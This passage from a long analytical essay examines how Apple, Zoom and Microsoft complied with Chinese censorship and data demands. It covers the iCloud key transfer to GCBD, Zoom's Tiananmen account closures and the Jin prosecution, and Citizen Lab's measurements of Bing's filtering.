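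Apple's removal of ICEBlock in 2025 does not fit Cook's 2017 explanation that Apple could resist the FBI because American law supported it. American law also gave Apple good grounds to keep ICEBlock, since Bondi had no court order and, as the Eyes Up ruling suggests, probably no right to demand the app's removal. HKmap.live is a similar case, in which Apple relied on a judgement about safety while under political pressure. Apple's topic screening in China also went beyond carrying out orders. In each case Apple had some freedom to keep an app but did what officials wanted or probably wanted.

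It is harder to show that Apple's compliance encourages governments to ask for more. Russia's demands rose because Russia was blocking more of the internet, and Roskomnadzor did not need the Chinese example to know that Apple could remove apps. Roskomnadzor also made hundreds of demands to Google, even though Android users can install software from elsewhere. A government gains more when Apple agrees than when Google does, because most iPhone users must then open an account in another country's store or go without the app.

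## Apple's transfer of iCloud data to Guizhou

On 28 February 2018, seven months after it began removing VPN apps from its Chinese store, Apple turned over its iCloud service in mainland China to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the government of Guizhou Province. iCloud stores people's emails, contacts, photos and files online, and can back up most of what is on a phone. Apple also moved the encryption keys to China, which mattered more than moving the data because the stored data is unreadable without them.

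### Which iCloud data Apple can read

Apple encrypts everything in iCloud but keeps the keys to much of it. In *Apple in China*, a January 2018 blog post, the cryptographer Matthew Green offered a test of who controls a key. If someone slips in a mud puddle, destroys their phone and forgets their password, and Apple's support staff can still recover the data, then the user does not control the key. Apple could recover most iCloud data in this situation, so users did not control the keys to it.

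The table is based on Apple's *iCloud data security overview*. Standard protection applies unless users turn on Advanced Data Protection (ADP).

| Data | Who holds the keys under standard protection | Who holds them with ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, contacts, calendars | Apple | Apple |
| Phone backups, photos, notes, files in iCloud Drive | Apple | The user's devices |
| Stored messages | The user's devices, but a backup includes a copy of the key | The user's devices |
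| Passwords, health data, payment details | The user's devices | The user's devices |

iMessage is end-to-end encrypted, but someone who uses standard iCloud backup also gives Apple the key to their stored messages. Apple can then read both sides of a conversation, wherever the other person lives.

Apple keeps its copies of the keys in hardware security modules, physical devices that store keys and control their use. For the service that stores passwords, Green explained, the module releases a key only to someone who enters the right passcode, and it wipes the key after too many wrong guesses, even if Apple is the one guessing. But under standard protection, the modules that hold the keys to photos and backups let Apple decrypt the data to restore a phone or help a user who has forgotten a password. These modules protect the keys from thieves, but a government with the power to do so could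 still order Apple to use them.

When a user turns on Advanced Data Protection, their device makes the hardware security modules permanently delete Apple's copies of the iCloud encryption keys, according to Apple's *Advanced Data Protection for iCloud*. The device then creates new keys that Apple never receives.

### Why the location of the keys matters

In the United States, as Green noted, Apple stored most iCloud data on servers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies held only encrypted files, so an order to one of them would have produced nothing readable. GCBD could have had the same role, storing Chinese users' data in Guizhou while the keys were kept in the United States. Green thought this unlikely, because Chinese police would have needed help from California whenever they wanted to read something.

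*Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears* (2018), a Reuters story published by Arab News, reported that Apple would store the keys to Chinese iCloud accounts in China for the first time. Until then, any government that wanted the contents of a Chinese account had to go through the US legal system. Chinese police could now use China's legal system, in which they can issue warrants without a court's approval. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, said that "internal police procedures rather than independent court review" authorised their searches.

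As with Yahoo's servers, Chinese police can demand whatever is stored in China. For iCloud, the machines that store the encryption keys matter most.

### The move to GCBD

After the Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017, Apple said that new laws required cloud services in China to be run by Chinese companies and their data to stay in the country. The law's storage rule covers only critical infrastructure, but Apple's China team treated it as mandatory. The team warned Tim Cook that the authorities could shut iCloud down, according to The New York Times' *Censorship, Surveillance and Profits* (2021), an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with 17 current and former employees.

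Apple signed an agreement with the Guizhou government on 12 July 2017, according to Liu (2025) in *Chairman of Apple's Sole iCloud Operator in China Is Probed by Regulators*. Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018) puts the planned investment in a data centre there at $1 billion. GCBD, which operates iCloud in China, is close to the provincial authorities. Its chairman from December 2023 had been a vice mayor of Guiyang, the provincial capital.

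Apple announced the handover in January 2018 and notified users by email and on their phones. They could accept GCBD's terms, stop using iCloud or change the country of their account. Amnesty International noted that changing the country required a credit card and billing address outside China. By late February more than 99.9% of users had accepted. This is weak evidence that they were content with the change, since iPhones created an iCloud backup by default and the alternatives were inconvenient. Amnesty wanted Apple to switch iCloud off by default in China. Apple would not tell Reuters whether it planned to.

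Apple said it had "advocated against iCloud being subject to these laws" and lost. It also argued that closing iCloud in China would have left its customers with less privacy and security. That argument is plausible for people who would have moved their photos to a Chinese company's cloud, but less so for people who would have kept backups on their own computers.

MacRumors (2018) reported that in July GCBD moved the data again, to servers run by the state-owned China Telecom. Apple confirmed the move. By 2021 Apple was preparing dedicated data centres in Guiyang and Inner Mongolia.

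### What users agreed to

The 2018 terms gave Apple and GCBD the right to access data on GCBD's servers and share it with each other, according to a translation in That's Mags' *Apple Turns Over China iCloud Services to State-Owned Data Firm*. The Times found that Apple's terms in other countries had no such provision.

The current version of Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions* dates from 14 September 2026. It is a contract between the user and AIPO Cloud (Guizhou) Technology (GCBD). Apple has a position "equivalent to an additional party" when it provides support. GCBD "may have access" to what users store and may disclose it to officials to comply with "legal process or request". Chinese law governs the contract, and disputes go to arbitration in Beijing.

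### The keys and the devices that hold them

During the negotiations, Apple wanted to keep the keys in the United States and Chinese officials wanted them in China, two people close to the talks told the Times. The first agreement was deliberately vague on this point. Eight months after the law took effect, the keys were on their way to China, which surprised at least two Apple executives who had worked on the negotiations. The Times could not establish what had changed.

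Elsewhere, Apple usually stored its keys in modules made by the French company Thales. Two employees said China would not approve these, so Apple designed its own. Planning documents from early 2020 described devices that used low-cost hardware originally meant for the Apple TV and ran an older version of the iPhone's operating system, which hackers often target. Apple replied that the documents were partly out of date and that its Chinese data centres had its "very latest and most sophisticated protections".

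Green suggested that officials might have refused because they distrusted Western security hardware, found the Thales modules too hard to break into, or both. Hackett (2021), in *Apple's unholy compromises in China*, suggested general hostility to foreign technology as another possible reason, but wondered why China would then let Apple operate there at all. Apple's replacement was also an American design, so a simple ban on foreign equipment does not explain the decision. None of this establishes that officials wanted a device they could break into.

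### How a Chinese operator avoids a conflict with US law

US law has long barred American companies from giving user data to Chinese police, according to the Times. Before the transfer, Apple could cite this law when it refused a Chinese request. If Apple had moved the data and keys to China but kept running the service itself, it would have faced Chinese orders that US law forbade it to obey.

Apple gave GCBD legal ownership of the iCloud data, and the Chinese authorities send their requests for data to GCBD. Apple believes this arrangement shields it from American law, according to a person who helped create it, but this is a second-hand account of Apple's legal view, not a court ruling.

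Apple used its local partner in a more elaborate way than Skype or Microsoft did. GCBD met the requirement for a Chinese operator, and it could also obey orders that Apple could not legally obey itself. Because US and Chinese law conflicted, Apple transferred ownership of its customers' data to GCBD so that Chinese law would apply.

### What Apple means by controlling the keys

Apple has consistently said that it, rather than GCBD, controls the encryption keys. "We retain control of the encryption keys for our users' data," it said in 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics. It also said that it had never compromised the security of users' data in China.

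According to documents the Times obtained, GCBD's employees would physically manage the servers, and Apple's staff would mostly monitor them from abroad. The encryption keys would be in the same buildings as the data. This removes a protection that iCloud data has on Amazon's servers, where Amazon stores the files but does not have the keys on its premises.

Four independent security researchers and an Apple engineer reviewed the documents for the Times. Green said that Chinese intelligence having "physical control over your hardware" was a threat that Apple could not allow. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, was "convinced that they will have the ability to break into the servers". Both men were giving expert judgements about a planned system and had not examined the finished data centres. Apple itself seems to have treated the data centres as a risk. It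 planned to cut them off completely from the rest of its network, explaining that the Chinese government in effect owned them.

Apple's control of the encryption keys gives users little protection against a legal order, even if nobody can break in. Amnesty pointed out that Apple's promise not to build backdoors is meaningless if the police can get decrypted data just by saying they need it for a criminal investigation.

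Apple's claim about the keys is also hard to reconcile with the legal shield. If only Apple can use the keys, GCBD needs Apple's help to give the police readable data, so Apple takes part in the disclosure. If GCBD can provide readable data without Apple, Apple's control of the keys is not exclusive. An Apple subsidiary in China might make the data readable for GCBD. The 2026 terms name Apple Technology Services (Guizhou) as the company that may support GCBD, but do not explain how GCBD would answer a police request.

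### How much data the police have received

Nobody outside the companies and the Chinese government knows how many people's iCloud data the police have received. The Times found that Apple's compromises made it easier for the government to gain access, but found no evidence in the documents that it had done so.

Apple's transparency reports give some figures. From mid-2013 to mid-2017 it received 176 requests from China for account data and handed over no content, according to Reuters. The Times compared the three years before the Cybersecurity Law took effect with the three years after:

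| | Three years before June 2017 | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which Apple said it provided iCloud content | 0 | 9 |
| Requests for content that it challenged | 42 | 3 |

The second row is more informative. Apple had challenged the earlier requests because they were illegal under US law. Once GCBD became the provider, this objection largely no longer applied, and most of the challenges stopped.

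Nine cases is a small number for a country with millions of iCloud users. Apple gave content to US authorities in 10,781 cases between 2013 and June 2020. People close to Apple suggested that Chinese officials rarely need its data because they watch their citizens in many other ways. That may well be true, but Apple did not disclose how many accounts the nine cases involved, and one case can cover many people. Apple told Reuters that its reports would include requests for data in the Chinese centre, but outsiders cannot check whether GCBD tells Apple about every request, and China's secrecy law could forbid GCBD from doing so. The reports would also miss any data that officials took directly from the servers without a request.

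### Whether stronger encryption is available in mainland China

Mainland users can turn on Advanced Data Protection (ADP), according to the current terms of Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD). The terms describe it as end-to-end encryption for backups, photos, notes and files, and say that "we will not be able to help you recover data" protected this way. iMore's *iCloud's new end-to-end encryption feature is coming to China* reported that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said on the day Apple announced the feature that it would come to China. Apple extended it beyond the United States in January 2023.

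Some uncertainty remains. Apple's security guide warns that ADP "may not be available in all countries or regions", and *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) notes that Apple's ADP support pages do not mention GCBD accounts. The contract is better evidence than the general warning because it applies specifically to the mainland service, but it is not a technical test of how the feature works there.

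If Advanced Data Protection (ADP) works in China as Apple describes, it largely solves the problem of custody for the people who use it. Neither Apple nor Guizhou-Cloud Big Data would have the keys to their photos and backups, so the police would need one of their devices. The Times's 2021 findings would then be out of date for those users but still apply to everyone else. ADP is off by default and excludes children's accounts. It also leaves mail, contacts and calendars readable, so it would not have protected the email Shi Tao was convicted of sending.

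It is unclear why officials would insist on keeping the keys in China and then let users delete them. They may expect few people to turn ADP on, or they may have other ways to get the data.

### Britain's demand for access

The British government also wanted Apple to keep the ability to read iCloud data, and issued the company a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Such a notice requires a company to maintain the means of helping with investigations. The Washington Post revealed the notice in February 2025, and Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection (ADP) to new users in Britain that month, which left their backups, photos and eight other categories of data under standard protection.

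Apple said it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and never would. It could not switch ADP off for people who already had it, because only their own devices can change the setting. It promised to give them time to turn it off themselves, but had not set a deadline by November 2026.

Apple also challenged the government at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears some national security cases. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused. American officials objected to the notice too, and President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China", according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

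Britain reportedly withdrew the first notice and issued a second that covered only British users. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* that Apple had then gone back to the tribunal.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, rejecting the argument that confirmation would damage national security (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, say that no British court had ever confirmed such an order against the government's wishes. The contents of the notice remain secret, and the tribunal is hearing parts of the case in private.

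The tribunal has yet to decide whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple questions whether the Act lets the government regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. The government replies that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, and that elected governments and independent judges should make these decisions, not technology companies. Chinese officials could also argue that governments should decide instead of companies, but they could not point to independent judges.

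Apple could appeal in Britain, and it has already won on secrecy. This fits Cook's explanation that Apple resists where the law supports it. Apple also kept control of its British service instead of giving it to a state-owned company. But it withdrew ADP before any court had ruled on the notice, so new British users could not turn it on while the case went on, although iPhone owners in China now can, at least nominally.

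## Zoom's suspension of Tiananmen commemoration accounts

Zoom is a video-meeting company in San Jose, California. In May and June 2020, under pressure from Chinese officials, it closed accounts in the United States and Hong Kong whose owners were commemorating the Tiananmen killings. China's demands therefore had an extraterritorial effect, meaning that they affected people outside the country. Britain, by contrast, reportedly limited its second demand on Apple to British users.

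### Four meetings and five accounts

Zoom closed the accounts of Wang Dan and Zhou Fengsuo, Tiananmen activists living in exile in the United States, and Lee Cheuk-yan, a former Hong Kong legislator who helped start the city's annual vigil, according to ChinaFile's *China's Zoom Bomb* (2020). About 250 people had attended one of the meetings, including mothers of students killed in 1989, according to CyberScoop's *Zoom apologizes for disabling US accounts commemorating Tiananmen Square anniversary*. Zoom did not tell the three activists why it had acted, The Guardian's *USA* (2020) reported. After the news site Axios broke the story, a Zoom spokesman said that the company "must comply with applicable laws in the jurisdictions where we operate", according to Grant's *Zoom closed the accounts of U.S. based Chinese pro-democracy activists* (2020).

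Zoom gave a fuller explanation on 11 June 2020 in *Improving Our Policies as We Continue to Enable Global Collaboration*. Chinese officials had told the company that the commemorations were illegal in China and demanded that it end the meetings and close the hosts' accounts. Zoom said it ended three of four meetings because people in mainland China were taking part and it could not remove individual participants or block participants by country. It said that suspending hosts outside the mainland and ending whole meetings were both mistakes. It restored the accounts and promised that Chinese requests would no longer "impact anyone outside of mainland China".

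Zoom corrected this statement on 18 December, the day US prosecutors announced charges against a former employee. The June version, quoted by Marketplace (2020), said that Zoom had suspended three accounts, but the corrected version says five. Zoom had also said in June that it gave the Chinese government no user information, according to GigaLaw's *Zoom Says China Targets Meetings on Tiananmen Square Anniversary*, but in December it admitted sharing limited data about attendees in China and possibly the details of one meeting. The June version, reprinted in Sinocism's *Zoom's China censorship*, said that the government had notified Zoom of the four meetings. The corrected version says that Zoom was informed of them "or identified" them, which suggests that its own staff found some.

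The corrected statement does not date the meetings, but its details closely match those in a later criminal complaint. The table combines the two.

| Meeting | What Zoom did | Zoom's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for about 22 May, host in Hong Kong | Suspended the account beforehand | Mainland participants in an earlier meeting |
| 31 May, host in the US | Closed the account afterwards | Many mainland participants |
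| 3 June, hosts in the US | Ended one of three sessions and locked an account | Participants in China |
| 4 June, hosts in the US | Ended two of three sessions and closed two accounts | Mainland participants and, for one session, an apparent breach of Zoom's terms |

If the match is right, Zoom acted against hosts of all four meetings, although it said it had ended three. Its lack of a blocking tool explains why it shut down live meetings, but not why it closed an account after a meeting was over. Zoom said it closed the account "to prevent a subsequent illegal meeting", but the host was in the United States, where holding the meeting was legal.

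### How Zoom returned to China in 2019

Most of the evidence about what happened inside Zoom comes from the prosecution of Xinjiang Jin, also known as Julien Jin, who was Zoom's main contact with the Chinese authorities. The fullest source is the Justice Department's *Amended Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrants*, sworn by an FBI agent in April 2023. It calls the company "Company-1", but Zoom confirmed that Jin had worked there, according to Axios' *U.S. charges China-based Zoom employee for disrupting Tiananmen commemoration event* (2020). The complaint quotes many internal messages, but no court has tested its allegations.

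China blocked Zoom on 8 September 2019. Multinational customers could not reach their Chinese offices and urged Zoom to restore the service. Zoom also had about a third of its developers in China, according to Fortune (2020). Zoom's reply to the charges, *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020), says that China asked the company to confirm that it would obey Chinese law, which included appointing an in-house contact for police requests and moving Chinese users' data from the United States to a data centre in China. Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, met officials in October, and the company wrote a "rectification plan". China lifted the block on 17 November.

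According to the complaint, the plan included monitoring users' communications for forbidden political and religious views, including commemorations of 4 June. It also described what Zoom had already done to a critic of the Chinese government in New York and the critic's supporters. Zoom replied that it never carried out parts of the plan, such as working with a Chinese partner on software to analyse the content of meetings hosted in China.

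Yuan wanted the plan translated into English so that Zoom's chief legal officer and board could review it. Jin allegedly replied that he would delete a passage describing the monitoring as "global, not limited to China". If he did, they could not have seen from the translation that the monitoring extended beyond China.

### The liaison employee

From October 2018, Zoom had a written policy for police requests. Governments had to submit legal documents, and staff could take doubtful cases to Zoom's lawyers. The Justice Department alleges that Chinese requests bypassed this system and went straight to Jin's team. In a September 2019 email, Jin wrote that Chinese state security and internet police preferred to phone or meet his team, and that "we have to follow local law".

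These requests left less of a record than the one Yahoo received about Shi Tao, which came as a sealed order. Jin said officers let him check their identification but would not leave copies, and that state security wanted Zoom to sign a non-disclosure agreement. When Zoom's legal and compliance chiefs later asked for the documents behind the June closures, he told them none existed and suggested giving "Incites terrorism and violence" as the reason instead.

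The complaint describes Zoom staff acting against users in the United States as early as 2018. They moved the New York critic's meetings to a "quarantine zone", a server with slow connections, hoping the critic would stop using Zoom. That June, Jin closed about 15 US accounts he linked to the critic. In January 2019 the critic borrowed an employee's account for a call to Toronto, and the call went dead. The employee repeatedly contacted customer service, and Jin wrote in Zoom's internal record of the problem, "Maybe we'd better pretend not to know this ticket."

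Jin blocked five more US accounts around the Tiananmen anniversary in 2019 and emailed Zoom's chief executive and others about it. The email makes it less likely that he was simply a rogue employee, although he allegedly hid much of his later conduct. Zoom declined to answer detailed questions about what its executives knew, according to CyberScoop's *Zoom executives knew about key elements of plan to censor Chinese activists*.

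In spring 2020 Zoom blocked its China-based staff from accessing customer data stored in the United States. At about the same time, Chinese officials demanded that Zoom be able to end a forbidden meeting within one minute. Jin could no longer do this himself, so he asked colleagues in the United States for help. One of them objected that "the United States has freedom of speech", but later supplied user data at his request.

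### The invented complaints

Zoom's chief legal officer was now checking whether users were in China before applying Chinese law to them. This made it harder to close an American's account for commemorating Tiananmen, but Zoom could still close one for violating its terms of service. According to the complaint, Jin and others invented such violations.

On 3 June people using false identities sent Zoom reports of child abuse and incitement to violence at a commemoration hosted in the United States. The meeting was in Chinese, but the reports were all in English, which the FBI agent thought was for the benefit of decision-makers in America. A Zoom employee ended the session less than three minutes after the first report that named the correct host account.

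The organisers started again under another US account, and Jin asked Zoom to close that one too. The chief legal officer refused, saying Zoom could not apply "Chinese law to other countries". Billing and network records showed a US user, but Jin said he thought they were fake: "They speak chinese, not english."

The next morning Jin suggested joining another commemoration and reporting it as abusive, so that the American staff "may have evidence to suspend it". The chief legal officer asked a colleague whether the organiser was in China and famous. The colleague replied "super famous", and the chief legal officer authorised action. The account belonged to someone else, and a check would probably have shown that this person was in the United States.

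When the meeting resumed on a different account, participants appeared with profile pictures that included Islamic State flags. Some used the names of real critics of the Chinese government. Jin received 14 complaints in about 20 minutes, many with identical wording and spelling mistakes, and Zoom closed the meeting again. The criminal complaint alleges that Huang Yiwen, a Chinese civilian, had searched for violent and pornographic images that morning and controlled several of the accounts involved. The FBI later reviewed a video of the meeting and found that the only violence participants discussed was the army's in 1989.

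Human Rights Watch's *How Zoom Violated its Own Terms of Service* (2020) argues that a US employee knew about these schemes and helped anyway. It cites Jin's open suggestion to put the meeting in quarantine as though Zoom had a server problem. This is good evidence that his colleagues had reason to distrust him, but weaker evidence that they knew who had created the fake accounts. Prosecutors say he misled them.

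### User data and pressure on families

Zoom said it did not believe its staff had given the Chinese government information about users outside China, except for data on fewer than ten people. According to the complaint, a US employee sent Jin what appear to be the names, IP addresses and devices of everyone at the 31 May meeting, including people in the United States, Taiwan and Hong Kong. The complaint does not say whether Jin passed on the full list, but it does say he gave a police officer account information about the host of another meeting on US servers.

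The same employee also sent Jin about 23,000 account and user IDs after police asked about Zoom users in Xinjiang, where the government has detained large numbers of Uighurs. Zoom said the data was anonymised and that it had no reason to think the government had received it.

Chinese police detained one intended speaker two hours before the 31 May meeting. The next day, police sent the parents of a participant in Australia a screenshot showing their child at the meeting. The Justice Department's announcement of the original charges, *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*, says that Chinese authorities used information from Jin to intimidate participants and their families. The screenshot alone does not prove this, since anyone at the meeting could have taken it, and police had already contacted the same family in April.

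### The charges and the investigations of Zoom

In December 2020 prosecutors charged Jin with conspiracy to commit interstate harassment and with conspiracy to transfer means of identification unlawfully. He faces up to ten years in prison if convicted of both. Zoom dismissed him for breaking its policies and put other employees on leave. In April 2023 prosecutors added nine defendants, according to the Justice Department's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged*. Six were police officers, two worked for the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the ninth was Huang. The department believed all ten were in China and described them as at large. They are presumed innocent, and a trial is unlikely while they stay there.

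None of the ten worked for Zoom in the United States, but the company was also under investigation. In 2020, federal prosecutors in New York and California and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had demanded documents about privacy and security. The prosecutors also asked about Zoom's dealings with China.

Zoom set aside $18 million for a possible settlement with the SEC, but on 30 July 2025 the regulator told Zoom that it had finished its investigation and did not intend to recommend enforcement. Zoom reported this in its quarterly filing for the period to 30 April 2026, and said both prosecutors' investigations were continuing.

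### How Chinese law affected people in New York

Zoom's terms made customers subject to the law of the place where they used the service. A host in New York was therefore under US law, and applying local law consistently would have protected the host's account. Chinese law could at most have given Zoom a reason to exclude participants in China.

Chinese officials could put pressure on Zoom over a meeting in New York because they could block the service throughout China. Jin told colleagues that the internet police would block Zoom unless it dealt with "cn users" wherever they were. The FBI agent took the term to include people of Chinese descent living in the United States. Zoom later conceded that it "could have kept the meetings running", although it expected "significant repercussions". Yahoo had faced a similar choice.

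The presence of mainland participants was also a poor test of whether Chinese law should apply. According to the complaint, any participants from China in the 3 June meeting appear to have been working with Jin. If so, the people trying to close the meeting had created the connection to China that could justify closing it. An AI system moderating such a meeting would also have to decide whose law applied, and people could mislead it in the same way.

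The demand also affected meeting participants who were not hosts. One US host told the FBI that they had left China to escape the government's influence, but experienced it again while using an American service in America.

### Filtering by location

Zoom promised a tool that would remove or block participants based on their location, and had introduced one by December 2020, according to Gizmodo. Such a tool lets Zoom exclude someone in Shanghai while a host in New York continues the meeting. Zoom also required approval from its US lawyers for its handling of government requests, which addressed the problem of Jin's separate channel.

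Some evidence suggests that Zoom kept its promise to users abroad. In 2021 Chinese officials again asked it to act on Tiananmen commemorations, but according to the amended complaint there was no indication that it did. One official asked Zoom to block mainland users from certain political meetings, which the new tool allowed it to do.

Filtering by location, however, made censorship of mainland users more precise. When Zoom closed a whole meeting, it angered people abroad who could complain to journalists and members of Congress. If it removes only mainland participants, the others can continue and may not know why someone has left. Zoom's statement did not promise to explain the removal to anyone. Chinese officials also have less reason to tolerate a meeting for the sake of its foreign participants when they can ask Zoom to exclude only the people in China.

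A contributor to ChinaFile pointed out that Zoom's policy would let officials exclude mainland users from a single meeting or from all meetings. Amnesty International accused Zoom of turning a "blind eye" to repression in China while apologising to activists abroad, and said it "must put principles before profit". Human Rights Watch noted that Zoom had promised no measures to protect users in China. In its statement *Our Response to Zoom* (2020), Humanitarian China, one of the suspended hosts, held the company responsible for the free speech and security of customers in China and abroad.

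In its June statement, made before these criticisms, Zoom had defended its policy by saying that operating in more than 80 countries "requires compliance with local laws". It hoped that governments that cut their people off from the world would one day see that this was against their own interests. Refusing to filter might not have helped the mainland participants, since the authorities could have blocked Zoom completely, as they did in 2019. People in China would then have lost their work calls and family conversations as well as the commemorations.

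## Microsoft's censored versions of Bing and LinkedIn

Microsoft runs a censored version of its search engine, Bing, in mainland China. The filtering has several times affected users elsewhere, apparently by mistake. Zoom, by contrast, applied Chinese rules to people in New York because Chinese officials demanded it.

Microsoft stayed in China when Google stopped censoring its search results in 2010. Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that Google was overreacting, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026). Gates said in a television interview that China's efforts to censor the internet were "very limited" and easy to get round.

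### LinkedIn from 2014 to 2023

LinkedIn, a social network for professionals, opened a Chinese-language site in February 2014, almost three years before Microsoft bought the company. Its chief executive, Jeff Weiner, said LinkedIn disagreed with government censorship, but that staying out of China would deny Chinese professionals a way to connect with people elsewhere. He promised to restrict content only as far as the law required, to be open about the restrictions and to protect members' data.

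LinkedIn grew to more than 50 million members in China, but in March 2021 it stopped accepting new members there while it worked to comply with local law. The New York Times reported that China's internet regulator had reprimanded the company for failing to control political content.

In 2021 LinkedIn also told some foreign journalists and academics that it was hiding their profiles in China because they contained prohibited material. One was Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian, who covered China for Axios. People elsewhere could still see the profiles, and LinkedIn offered to review a profile if its owner changed it. But each member has only one profile, so a journalist in Washington who accepted would have censored it for readers in every country.

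In October 2021 Microsoft announced that it would close the Chinese version of LinkedIn, citing a "challenging operating environment". Bloomberg notes that the announcement followed criticism over the blocked profiles. That December LinkedIn replaced the site with InCareer, a jobs app that didn't let members publish posts. It closed InCareer in August 2023, blaming strong competition and the economy.

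LinkedIn's nine years of compliance gave Chinese professionals more than seven years of access to a large Western social network without a VPN, while the authorities blocked Facebook and Twitter. But compliance did not protect LinkedIn from the regulator, and the censorship eventually extended to what foreigners wrote about their own careers. Competition may well be the real reason for the final closure, although by then LinkedIn had removed the social network that distinguished it from Chinese job sites.

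### Bing's first week in China

Microsoft opened Bing in China on 1 June 2009, three days before the twentieth anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. The company had government approval and had already planned to censor results, but the authorities blocked the site almost immediately. Microsoft's engineers suspected a technical fault until its lawyers learned from officials that the government was nervous about the anniversary. The company had to negotiate again before Bing could return.

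Ryan Gallagher described this episode for Bloomberg in 2024, drawing on current and former Microsoft employees. They said Microsoft decided to filter more than it had to because this was easier than risking another block. Much of Bing's filtering was therefore self-censorship. Software and human reviewers worked from a growing blacklist of websites, words and phrases. Some employees objected that the filtering went against Microsoft's own principles.

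Microsoft disputes this. It told Bloomberg that it removes results only in response to a narrow legal order, that it regularly pushes back, and that "Bing is the least censored search engine in China".

### How Citizen Lab compared Bing with Baidu

Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) allows a partial check of Microsoft's claim. It compared eight Chinese search services, including three web search engines (Bing, Baidu and Sogou). An empty results page can mean either that a filter removed everything or that nothing matched, so the researchers used searches that were certain to have matches. On Bing, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the phrase they were testing. If Bing returned nothing, the phrase had triggered a filter.

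For a sensitive search, however, Bing usually showed only pages from a list of approved websites, most of them Chinese news outlets, instead of returning nothing. To detect this, the researchers limited the search to microsoft.com, which was unlikely to be on the list, so a censored search would return no results. When a long string of text triggered the filter, they cut it down until they had isolated the words responsible.

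The researchers tested the names of 18,863 well-known people, then 505,903 keywords that other Chinese products had censored. They also checked which websites each search engine still showed for 83 sensitive names.

| | Baidu | Bing | Sogou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names filtered, out of 18,863 | 219 | 189 | 282 |
| Websites found on its approved lists | About 70 or 300, depending on the search | 92 | 13 to 67, depending on the search |

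Bing filtered the fewest names and had fewer filtering rules in total than Baidu. But a single broad rule can affect more searches than hundreds of narrow ones. Baidu had 559 rules containing 习, the character for President Xi Jinping's surname, many of them aimed at particular nicknames or puns. Bing had one, which covered any search containing the character, including searches for the actress Xi Xue, who shares the surname.

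Citizen Lab estimated the reach of each censorship rule by counting the web pages that contained all its words. On this measure, Bing censored slightly less than Baidu overall. It censored more on politics and religion, but less on pornography, illegal goods and other crime.

The measure is rough. It counts web pages rather than the searches people make. The character 习 also appears in the ordinary Chinese words for "study" and "habit", so if Bing made exceptions for such words, counting every page with the character would exaggerate the reach of its rule. The researchers noticed that neighbouring characters sometimes changed whether Bing filtered a phrase. But adding up the pages for each rule counts some pages many times, which probably inflates Baidu's total more than Bing's. The lists of approved websites, which do not depend on this measure, also suggest that Bing was stricter than Baidu,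 though less strict than Sogou.

Microsoft first told Fox News that it had not yet been able to analyse the findings fully. It later claimed that Bing was the least censored search engine, which is defensible if one counts names or rules. The claim is much weaker for political and religious searches, where users would most want a foreign alternative to Baidu.

### A later test of Bing Translate

In late 2023 researchers from the same laboratory tested Microsoft's translation service against four Chinese ones. *Lost in Translation* (Ruo, Knockel and Reichert, 2024) reports that tests with their main list of keywords found 31 filtering rules in Bing Translate, 131 in Baidu's service, 2,452 in Tencent's and 9,414 in Youdao's. The researchers could not finish this test on Alibaba's service. Bing's rules also seemed no broader than its competitors', and the researchers thought Bing Translate might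 be the least censored popular translator available in China.

When a text triggered a censorship rule, Bing Translate deleted the entire translation without explanation, while Baidu and Youdao removed only the sentence or line concerned. A Bing user could therefore lose the translation of a long article because it mentioned Xi once.

This probably explains why press coverage of the research gave the opposite impression. Chiu (2024), in *Microsoft Bing's censorship in China is even "more extreme" than Chinese companies'*, reported that Microsoft's search and translation services censored more than their Chinese competitors. Microsoft's translation service does remove more text when it finds a forbidden word, but it does not forbid more words.

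### Why a foreign company may filter too much

Companies have to guess what China's vague rules forbid. Regulations that took effect in 2020 tell people who post online to avoid "indecency, vulgarity, and kitsch". Official clean-up campaigns have also targeted "historical nihilism", a label for accounts of the past that the Communist Party rejects.

Because officials may punish Microsoft for removing too little, it is safer for the company to guess too broadly about what to remove from Bing. Most users will not notice the extra removals, since they still see a page of results. Ruo and colleagues note that foreign services risk being blocked, as Bing was in 2009. In December 2021 the government also made Bing switch off its search suggestions in China for 30 days.

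Precise rules also take more work, because someone has to think of hundreds of nicknames for Xi and keep up with new ones, whereas blocking one Chinese character takes a moment. Bing had under 7% of users in China in March 2022, so Microsoft had less reason than Baidu to pay for this work. Chinese companies also lose customers if their services become less useful, which experts told Rest of World gives them a motive to censor less severely.

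Domestic companies may also receive more informal guidance. If Baidu's managers can ask an official what a new campaign is meant to target, they can write narrower rules than a foreign company that has to work from the published text. This would fit the difference between Baidu's 559 rules and Bing's single rule, but there is little public evidence for it.

Microsoft ran Bing Translate under the same laws and the same threat of blocking, but gave it fewer censorship rules than its Chinese rivals had. Although officials may care less about translation than about search, the difference suggests that Microsoft had some choice about how much to filter, as TOM did with Skype.

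### Tank man

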